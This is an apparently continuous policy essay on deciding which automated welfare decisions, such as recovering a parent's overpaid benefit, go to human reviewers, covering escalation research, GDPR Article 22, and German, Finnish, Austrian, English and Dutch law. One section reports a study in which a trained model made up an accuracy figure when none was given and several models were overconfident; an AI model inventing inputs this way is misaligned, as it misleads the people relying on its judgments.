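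Even a perfect prediction of disagreement would not explain its cause, which might be a simple oversight. To deal with careless labels, Ni and colleagues limited their high-disagreement test to items on which at least two people had departed from the majority. An agency could go further and ask the caseworkers for their reasons. If one cites a ruling that the others missed, the case may have been settled all along. If they cite the same law and facts and still differ, that is good evidence that the case is open.

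Wang doubts that the agency could simply ask people to label the open cases, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or ignorance, and the specialists who can are not representative of the public. For an agency's purposes, though, it might be enough to ask caseworkers an easier question, which is whether a colleague might lawfully have decided the other way. They could answer this without having any theory of value.

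### Conflict between stated principles

If an agency writes down its principles, software can check whether they conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) did this for chatbot training data in which people choose the better of two responses. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and used the language model GPT-4o to label which response, if any, each principle favoured. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if two favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either.

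Conflict occurred in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Escalating that many might be manageable, but Wang objects that conflict in this sense essentially means that both options are on the Pareto front. The objection looks strong for overpayments. A principle of recovering public money always favours recovery, and a principle of protecting family income nearly always favours a waiver, so even a millionaire's debt would count as a conflict. The trigger also misses cases in which no principle favours either option. Buyl and colleagues think these cases give the decision-maker even more discretion, since no stated principle can explain the choice.

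When the principles were in consensus, the people who labelled the data still chose the other response 29 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Some probably were, but the list of principles may also have been incomplete, or GPT-4o may have misapplied it. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, as expected, because its own judgments had defined the consensus. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a response is cruel can itself take discretion.

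### Language models that escalate when unsure

An agency can also give the parent's file to a language model and instruct it to escalate if it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which it escalated half of the cases. This was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100 per cent, so they would probably escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right. When the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, they were overconfident in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. An agency that switched models could therefore change who gets a human reviewer without meaning to.

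Instructions and training helped. When an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65 per cent of the time, rising to 87 per cent when it was given the cost ratio and more time to reason. A small model trained to work through the cost calculation made the right choice almost every time, even on a task it was not trained on. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, this model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and its success rate fell to about 84 per cent. The training taught it the calculation, which is of little use in the parent's case because there is no accuracy figure to put into it.

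Moral dilemmas are closer to the parent's case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of the models scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. In one, the car must kill either two elderly pedestrians or three passengers. The task was to predict which option a survey respondent had chosen, and the models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the scenarios. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognised there was no objectively correct answer. They may be right, but the models predicted the respondent's choice correctly only 40 to 71 per cent of the time, so uncertainty about that choice was also a reason to escalate. A crash that will kill someone either way is also far easier to recognise as a dilemma than a routine letter about 3,000 euros.

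A more direct test is whether a model notices when its information does not settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models people's rankings of single items and asked about combinations. A ranking of A, B, C, D, for example, does not show whether someone would prefer A and D together or B and C together. On almost every such question, all four models chose the combination with the highest-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when the alternative contained twenty items and their choice only one. A model might likewise decide that livelihood, or public money, always comes first, and apply that rule to every parent without anyone having chosen it.

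On one type of question, offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise the unsettled cases, but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the information settled the question. The four models tested are no longer the newest, but an agency would still need to run the same kind of test on whichever model it used, mixing settled and unsettled cases.

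### Legal triggers

A designer can write the trigger into the procedure instead of relying on a model's judgment. The system would escalate every case in which the agency caused the overpayment and the outcome depends on the word "unreasonable". Citron's signs of a standard, such as "may" or a provision for extenuating circumstances, would supply most of the triggers. Anyone, including the parent, can check such a trigger, and it stays the same when the agency buys a new model.

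It also escalates too many cases, including that of the parent with 20,000 euros in the bank. An agency can send fewer cases to reviewers by deciding clear types of case in advance, as American states can with blanket waivers. It is harder to prevent the system from missing an open question in a word that nobody thought to list. For example, a rule that counts a family's "income" looks mechanical, but it leaves open whether to count rent that a grandparent pays directly to the landlord.

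The agency might also escalate a single question instead of the whole file, as Florida did when a caseworker decided whether a family was suffering hardship. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this approach on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and combined AI scores for all ten with human judgments on only three. The resulting predictions of a paper's overall score were almost as accurate as those based on human judgments of all ten. However, a language model had extracted the human judgments from published reviews, which probably made the result look better than it would have otherwise.

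This saves reviewers' time when the difficulty lies in one factor. In the parent's case, however, everyone might agree that the hardship is moderate and that a waiver would be moderately unfair to others, but still have to decide how to weigh the two. Asking about either factor alone would not resolve that. Tan and colleagues, who leave the final decision to a person, note that two reviewers can judge the parts the same way and reach different overall scores.

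### The case that no reviewer sees

Any of these triggers can fail in two ways. It can escalate a case unnecessarily, which wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer notices and can complain. It can also miss an open case, and then the system sends out the demand for repayment and no reviewer ever sees the file.

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 overpayments a year, of which 500 are open. The system escalates 1,000 cases, including 400 of the open ones. The reviewers can report that 600 escalations were unnecessary, and a manager may conclude that the system is too cautious. But the reviewers never see the 9,000 cases that the system decided alone, so they cannot report that 100 of those were open. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on learning to defer, describes a version of this problem called bandit feedback, in which a system learns only the result of the action it took.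 When the system keeps a case, the agency does not learn what a reviewer would have decided. If the agency later trains a new model on the system's decisions, it will teach the model that such cases have one answer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to people. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it says that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that a system may carry on even after detecting high uncertainty if nobody has built a way for it to hand over the case. The EDPS recommends safeguards that stop or alter a system's actions when it reaches its limits, and confidence scores for the people who supervise it.

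The EDPS also describes cases a welfare system should escalate, such as income records that conflict with the claimant's declaration or hardship that no document proves. Those are mainly problems of evidence. The overpaid parent's documents are complete and consistent, so a system built around such examples could fail to escalate the case. Novelty rejection, a technique in Hendrickx and colleagues' survey, escalates cases unlike any in the training data. It could also miss the parent's case, because an agency may have thousands of similar files.

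Appeals reveal some missed cases, but only when people object. Having reviewers decide a random sample of the cases the system kept is a more dependable check. In the example above, a sample of 900 of the 9,000 cases would contain about ten of the missed ones, enough for a rough estimate of the total. The review would help those ten families only if the agency could still reopen their cases, and some of them might already have started to repay.

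## Human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR and related law

An agency needs legal permission to let software alone decide 9,000 of its 10,000 overpayment cases. In the European Union, the main restriction is Article 22 of the GDPR, the regulation on how organisations may use personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions, with safeguards for the people concerned.

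According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), European data protection regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition rather than a right that people have to claim. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of 2023. An organisation must therefore comply even if nobody complains, so the article also protects people who never learn that a machine decided their case.

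### From "solely" to the right to contest

If software calculates a demand for repayment and sends it without anyone opening the file, the decision is solely automated. If a caseworker approves the demand first, whether the decision is still solely automated depends on what the caseworker actually did.

Article 22 can apply to decisions made by simple software. It covers automated decisions "including profiling", whereas the 1995 directive was limited to profiling. In their guidelines, the European regulators take this wording to mean that a decision can fall under the article without any profiling, and they give the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence.

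A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit, and an order to repay 3,000 euros seems just as clear. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text that precedes the GDPR's articles, mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Choosing which advertisement to show someone normally has too little effect to qualify.

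Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency could hardly rely on consent, because a parent who depends on the agency is not free to refuse. There is no contract either, so the agency would need a law that authorises automated recovery. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about the parent's health, Article 22(4) also requires either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

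Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not apply to decisions authorised by law, for which the authorising law must itself contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list these safeguards, but Recital 71 mentions human intervention, and the Court of Justice relied on that recital in SCHUFA when it described what such a law must provide. The parent could therefore probably get a person to look at the case, but would have to check the national statute to find out how.

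People can contest a decision properly only if they know how it was made. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo notes that an organisation that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to the competent authority or court, and cannot just refuse to answer. In the parent's case, a proper explanation might include the weights the software used, such as 0.6 for public money and 0.4 for the family's livelihood. The parent could then dispute those weights, which they could not do if the letter stated only that recovery was "not unreasonable".

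### A person who decides and a person on request

Article 22 involves people at two easily confused points. If a caseworker genuinely decides the parent's case before the demand goes out, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22(1) does not apply and the agency needs none of the exceptions.

If a person reviews the decision only afterwards, at the parent's request, the original decision was still solely automated and the agency still needed an exception for it. The later review is one of the safeguards that go with the exception. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is mainly about the person who decides beforehand, but the authority considers its advice relevant to later reviews too.

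Mandatory sign-off is meant to take every case outside Article 22, whereas an agency that offers only appeals needs an exception for every case. Under selective escalation, the 1,000 cases that the agency's system escalates fall outside Article 22(1) if reviewers genuinely decide them. The other 9,000 remain within it, even if they are simple and the system chose well which cases to escalate. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises it to decide those 9,000 automatically.

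If the parent's case is open and the software has already demanded the money, a reviewer who may only correct errors will let the demand stand. The statute allowed recovery, so there is no error to correct. The parent has a real chance of a waiver only if the reviewer may decide afresh. Article 22 does not specify which kind of review it requires. The European guidelines expect the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. That fits a fresh decision better than a search for errors, but it doesn't settle which one Article 22 requires.

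### When involvement is meaningful

The European guidelines date from 2017, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, endorsed them in 2018. Under the passages quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

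The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute of this kind in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud that its software had helped detect, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what knowledge and qualifications the employees had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The court concluded that human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. An organisation that relies on human review must therefore be able to show what its reviewers did and that they were equipped to do it.

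In a later case, the Dutch authority fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 over software that suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated those with low ratings. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), no human was involved in these decisions, and the investigation began with a complaint from 171 French drivers. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and will appeal. The company says it ended both practices by 2022. Regulators evidently enforce Article 22 more seriously than they did its predecessor, but this case gives little guidance on how much a reviewer must do, because there was no reviewer.

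The SCHUFA judgment, C-634/21, concerns a harder situation, in which one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline and argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

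The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the woman could not have obtained what the GDPR entitles her to from either organisation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it had produced the score, would not have counted as having made a decision.

The SCHUFA judgment makes it riskier for an organisation to rely on a person who is involved only at the end of the process. Suppose the benefits software scores how reasonable it would be to recover each overpayment, and caseworkers recover the money in almost every case that scores above 60. A court might treat the score as the decision, even though a caseworker signed each letter. That would extend the judgment somewhat, since SCHUFA involved two companies and a prediction about a person's ability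 to pay. The Court also did not define how much reliance on a score counts as strong. A caseworker who works through the file and reaches the same result as the score has arguably not drawn on it strongly.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens issued its guidance as a consultation document in March 2025, for people who design or carry out reviews. It covers the reviewer's abilities, the technology, the process (including workload and authority) and how the organisation trains and monitors its staff. Reviewers should be able to consider information the algorithm did not have. If they have no room to judge what is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount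 look like fraud.

Those examples involve facts that the software lacked or misread. In the parent's case, a caseworker who adds no new information may still be doing the job properly. What the guidance calls human discretion is more relevant to the parent, although the authority concedes that what makes an intervention human is perhaps the question with the least clear answer. Developers who turn a policy into code have to choose which factors and exceptions to include, and a reviewer can restore some of the nuance lost.

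The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people find it hard to maintain a judgment of this kind when it conflicts with a precise number. An interviewer may think that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then doubt it because the software gave the applicant a nine. Employers can also pressure reviewers, as in the authority's example of a company that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A benefits agency that set its caseworkers a target for recovered money would put them in a similar position.

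The authority does not present its guidance as a checklist. It accepts that human reviewers have faults too, since they may be prejudiced or struggle to keep all the relevant factors in mind at once.

### The law in December 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, unless the decisions involve sensitive data, for which stricter conditions apply. But they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

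The UK law also puts the regulators' test in the statute. A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. British organisations therefore have less reason to involve a person in every decision, and the people affected depend more on the review they can request afterwards.

California has written a more detailed test for businesses, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. They do not apply to government agencies, so a Californian in the overpaid parent's position could not rely on them.

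In the EU, the text of Article 22 may change too. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law proposed in November 2025, would have reworded the article to list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. A bank could then automate a loan decision under the contract exception without having to show that its staff could not make it.

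National governments in the Council have changed their position on this more than once. The digital rights group EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, amends the article again. It restores the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions and keeps the right to human intervention, but a recital retains the Commission's point about contracts.

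The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. SCL, a British society for technology law, does not mention Article 22 in its summary of the main changes to the GDPR. This suggests that any change to the article is not among the more prominent ones, but it does not show whether the May wording survived.

The European Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking*. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed its position, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The Commission's point about contracts would not affect the overpaid parent anyway, because the agency's permission would have to come from a law.

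Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act regulates how developers build certain systems. Under its Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The aim of this oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in the wording quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants.

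The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. A trained model that decided whether to reclaim the parent's 3,000 euros would probably count as high-risk. A program that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it. Article 14 of the Act does not require a person to decide each case. An agency might comply by having trained supervisors watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, but that would not help with an open case that looks routine.

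The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council gave final approval to amendments on 29 June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and the other uses on the same list. Until then, an agency's duties to involve a person come mainly from the GDPR and national law.

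### Which cases the rules cover

None of these laws applies because a case is open. Their triggers, and the people they provide for, are as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Decides the case, which takes it outside the rule |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Such a decision, made under the contract or consent exception | Reviews the case on request |
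| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Reviews the case on request |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system with a high-risk use | Oversees the system and can intervene |

Like the parent, a millionaire might owe the agency 3,000 euros because of the agency's own mistake. The law plainly requires the millionaire to repay but leaves the parent's case open. If software sends both of them a demand, Article 22 treats the two decisions alike, because both are solely automated and have legal effects. If a national law authorised automated recovery in general, the agency could even assign its caseworkers to cases like the millionaire's and leave the open cases to the software without breaching Article 22.

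The laws also don't cover open questions with small effects. A housing association's software might have to decide whether a dripping tap or a broken doorbell is the more "urgent" repair. The association's policy may well leave this open, but the effect on either tenant is too small for Article 22 to apply. Leaving out such choices seems sensible for a single repair, but less so if the software makes thousands of them and the same tenants always wait longest.

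This approach is practical because a regulator can investigate what effect a decision had and whether anyone took part in it. Lawyers disagree about whether the word "unreasonable" settles a particular case, and an organisation could declare all its cases clear to save money on reviewers. A trigger based on effects also protects people in clear cases, where software can still get the facts or the law wrong.

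The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens comes closest to addressing the parent's problem. It says that the more a decision relies on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suitable it is for an algorithm alone. That might persuade an agency not to automate waivers at all, but it would not help a designer pick out the parent's file from 10,000 others, most of which the law does settle.

National legislatures could fill this gap. A law that authorises automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b) must contain suitable safeguards, and these could include a duty to send open cases to a person before the decision takes effect. The GDPR leaves that choice to each country, and some countries already restrict automation where officials have discretion.

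## Discretion that administrative law keeps for officials

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). The provision appears in Lexmea's online edition of the statute, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*.

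*Ermessen* (discretion) is an official's legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes. German statutes usually confer it with the word "may". *Beurteilungsspielraum* (margin of judgment) applies at an earlier step, when the official decides whether the facts meet a condition in the statute. In a few fields, such as marking state examinations, German courts accept the authority's assessment unless it rests on a wrong fact, a procedural fault or an irrelevant consideration.

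Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on a decision's effects, whereas whether section 35a applies depends on the kind of thinking the decision needs. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, find that authorities have hardly used section 35a, and give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations as practical examples. Some German lawyers add traffic lights, which order drivers to stop without anyone considering the individual driver.

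### "May" and "unreasonable" in German law

Whether section 35a would bar software from deciding the overpaid parent's case depends on the statute's wording. If the statute says the agency "may" waive the debt, the agency has discretion, and a person must decide.

The parent's statute uses the word "unreasonable" instead. German courts generally treat an open word like this as having one correct application, much as Dworkin thought, and they can fully review how the agency applied it. The agency would then probably have neither discretion nor a margin of judgment, so section 35a would not stop a legislature from letting software decide the case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give "prevailing public interest" as an example of wording that courts can fully review but an algorithm cannot handle. Some scholars want to read section 35a as excluding such decisions from automation too, but its drafting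 history does not support that reading.

The German test depends on whether the authority or a court makes the final decision. This overlaps with whether the norms settle the case, but one caseworker could be as undecided over "may" as another is over "unreasonable", and section 35a would still protect only one of the two parents.

Conversely, a statute sometimes says "may" when only one outcome would be lawful on the facts, for instance because recovery would certainly make the family homeless. German lawyers say that discretion has shrunk to zero, and an automated decision may then be lawful. An authority can also bind itself with internal rules on how it will use its discretion, which Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call a borderline case.

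If an authority breaches section 35a, its decision is unlawful but usually not void, and a court may let it stand if the breach made no difference to the outcome. But if software decided something that required discretion, the decision may be void because nobody exercised that discretion.

Most German states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 leaves out its exclusion of discretionary decisions. It requires authorities to check regularly that their decision algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and to offer advice and hearings with a person.

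### Risk filters, random checks and a text box

A real German benefits agency would apply a different rule because tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes. Both codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that this leaves the administration to decide what to automate.

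The tax code describes three ways a return can reach an official. A risk management system can flag it as unusual, using criteria that the tax authorities keep secret so that people cannot tailor their returns to avoid being flagged. It can be selected at random. Or the taxpayer can fill in a field of the return meant for this purpose, which itself counts as a reason for an official to process the case.

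The risk filter would probably miss the parent's ordinary-looking file, though random selection might catch it. The text field is the most interesting of the three for open cases, because it lets the person affected escalate the case before a decision.

A benefits agency could copy this by writing to the parent before it demands the 3,000 euros and asking whether there is anything an official should consider. The parent would not have to prove that the word "unreasonable" is open to interpretation. But a parent who does not know that the box matters, or who assumes that the computer must be right, may leave it blank. The social code requires an agency to consider relevant facts that its automated process would miss, but unlike the tax code, it does not specify how people should ask for this.

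### Finland's advance consideration

Finland's rules come closer to addressing whether a case is open. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration. The authority assesses this in advance. It must also write the processing rules beforehand, based on the applicable law. That requirement excludes a model that has learned its own criteria from old decisions.

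Alternatively, if part of a matter needs individual consideration, an official can assess that part and the software can do the rest, as in Florida. In the parent's case, an official would decide whether recovery is unreasonable, and the software would calculate the debt, set the instalments and send the letter.

People must normally be able to request a review of an automated decision free of charge, and software may not decide that request. A separate law on information management requires the authority to adopt a formal decision before it starts using an automated decision system, so there is a record of who judged that these cases needed no individual consideration.

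The Finnish test still relies on the authority to notice what needs consideration. Much of what *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes in European benefits systems looks suitable for automation by this standard. One system checks whether an unemployed person meets every condition and then calculates the payment from their average daily salary. But what counts as "salary", like what counts as "income", can be an open question that is easy to miss. The Swedish town of Trelleborg automated several kinds of welfare decision, and neither its officials nor the company that built the system explained satisfactorily how it worked. A journalist had to go to court to establish that the source code was a public document.

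### Austria's decision to allow discretion

Austria has chosen differently from Germany. APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the upper house of parliament approved on 8 October a law on fully automated decisions, against the votes of the opposition. The government's bill of June 2026 (Parlament Österreich, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*) lets the highest authority in a field list by regulation the matters that software may decide. If it issues no regulation, the authority that handles the cases can do so itself. Each matter must be suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology.

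Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to a draft of the law from March, explain that an authority can automate discretionary decisions where it can fix in advance how it will use its discretion. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that the law as passed covers such cases too. A ministry could therefore declare that recovery is "unreasonable" below a certain income and have software apply that threshold to everyone. This would turn a standard into a rule, which Citron warned against, but the ministry would do it openly, rather than a programmer doing it by accident.

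In exchange, people get an unusually strong remedy. Anyone who receives a fully automated decision can object within two weeks, and according to Heute they need not give a reason. The objection cancels the decision, and software may not make the new one. For the parent, this would be better than a review limited to finding errors, because the demand would lapse and an official would decide afresh whether to recover the money. But a parent who misses the deadline loses this right.

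Critics of the law doubt that this is enough. The digital rights group epicenter.works considers the law's scope too wide, partly because a higher authority sets it by regulation. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, objected that the draft attributed automated decisions only to "the authority", and argued that a human being should bear final responsibility. In 1987, Austria's Constitutional Court had accepted computer-generated decisions without a named official, as long as the authority actually had a determining influence on the process. An authority can meet that condition more easily with fixed rules, which an official can read and approve beforehand, than with a model that learns.

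### Policies that officials must be willing to reconsider

English law has no equivalent of section 35a, but it has a judge-made rule that a public body must not "fetter" its discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that it stops considering exceptions.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reported in 1971. A statute allowed the government to make grants towards new industrial equipment, and officials adopted a policy of refusing them for any item costing less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders, but each cost only about 20 pounds, so officials refused it a grant. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the company. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something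 new to say".

An agency could comply with this rule while software applies its policy to most cases, if anyone who thinks their case is different can write to an official who has the power to depart from the policy. A system that sends demands and gives people no such official to contact would probably breach the rule, because a program that accepts only the answers on its form cannot process a new argument.

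This rule matters more now that the UK has relaxed its data protection law. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that all automated decisions must still comply with administrative law.

The rule against fettering helps the overpaid parent less than it first seems. It protects people with something new to say, and the family's income, rent and debts may be exactly what the agency had in mind when it adopted a policy of recovering every such overpayment. In that case the agency has used its discretion once for everybody, which English law generally allows.

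Dutch law goes further. Under section 4:84 of its General Administrative Law Act, an authority must follow its policy rules unless special circumstances would make the consequences disproportionate to the aims of the rule. In 2016 the country's highest general administrative court, a division of the Council of State, held that circumstances could count as special even if the authority had already considered them when writing the rule. A parent in ordinary financial trouble could therefore argue that the policy is too harsh in their case without showing that their situation is unusual.

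### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Section 4:84 applies to an authority's own policy, but sometimes the statute itself is harsh. Dutch legislators therefore often add a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the statute where it would cause serious unfairness. The general act on income-related benefits did not have such a clause until 2020, which was too late for many families.

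The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and required parents to pay part of the childcare costs. If parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority often reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of tens of thousands. Officials believed that the law required this, and for years the Council of State agreed with them. Parents who explained that they would lose their homes were told that hardship made no difference.

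From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, with nationality among its inputs. The authority sent applications with high scores to officials for checking. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those officials received no explanation of why the model had picked out a family. The system escalated cases to them as suspicious, and they did not think they had any power to be lenient.

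On 23 October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position, although the statutory provision on recovery had not changed. It held that parents who had paid part of their share could keep part of the benefit, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family when deciding how much to reclaim. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

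Human officials and judges took part in this failure throughout, so automation alone does not explain it. Requiring a human to sign off on every demand would have changed little while they believed that the law gave them no choice. An escalation rule like Germany's would also have failed, because the authority would have declared in good faith that it had no discretion.

### Referral at the border

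Border control has some of the largest systems in which software picks out cases and people decide them. Under the EU's directive on passenger name records, national units compare airline passengers' data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify unknown suspects. An official must examine each match individually before the unit passes it on, and no authority may rely on the automated comparison alone to make a decision that seriously harms someone.

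The Court of Justice examined these rules in June 2022, in case C-817/19. It noted that human review in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated comparison to be false positives. The Court saw this as a reason to insist on careful review with clear criteria. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human involvement, partly because it might then be impossible to explain a match to the reviewer or the passenger.

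Reviewers clearly make a difference here, but most of their work is probably factual, such as establishing that a passenger only shares a name with a suspect. They succeed because they can look at information the comparison did not use. The parent's reviewer has no such advantage, so we cannot infer from the figure how often a second look would change the outcome of an open case.

The EU's planned travel authorisation, ETIAS, divides the work more sharply between software and officials. Travellers who need no visa for a short stay will apply online, and the system will compare their answers with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If there is no match, the system will grant the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, staff will check that it concerns the applicant, and then an official in a member state will decide. That official must assess the security, migration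 or health risk individually and may not refuse automatically because a risk indicator matched. The EU scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026, with a transitional period of at least six months, so it is too early to know how officials will use this discretion.

Judging whether somebody poses a "risk" leaves more room for values than matching a name does, since two officials with the same file might tolerate different levels of risk. But ETIAS refers applications because something matched, without checking whether the decision involves that kind of difficulty.

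In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and it later extended this to all countries. The software identifies routine applications and confirms that these applicants meet the eligibility requirements. An officer still checks for grounds to exclude them, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The software does not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

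### Systems that may approve but not refuse

Under ETIAS and the Canadian triage, software may grant all or part of a request, but only a person may refuse it. Finnish law has a milder version of this rule, since an authority need not offer the usual free review of an automated decision that simply grants a person's request. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes a similar rule for a tool that would help distribute humanitarian aid. The tool may put households in a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". So far Nowak has trained it only on invented data.

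Under such a rule, software could waive the overpaid parent's debt but could not demand repayment. This would avoid much of the difficulty of recognising open cases, because no family would have to repay as a result of the software overlooking an open question. If the software wrongly treated an open case as a clear waiver, the parent would keep the money, and if it did anything else, a person would look at the file.

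This approach gives caseworkers many more cases. Suppose the agency has 10,000 overpayments and the software finds 2,000 clear waivers. Caseworkers must then decide the other 8,000, compared with 1,000 under the selective escalation described earlier. Most of those 8,000 would be clear cases like the millionaire's, and after a long run of them caseworkers may stop examining each one carefully.

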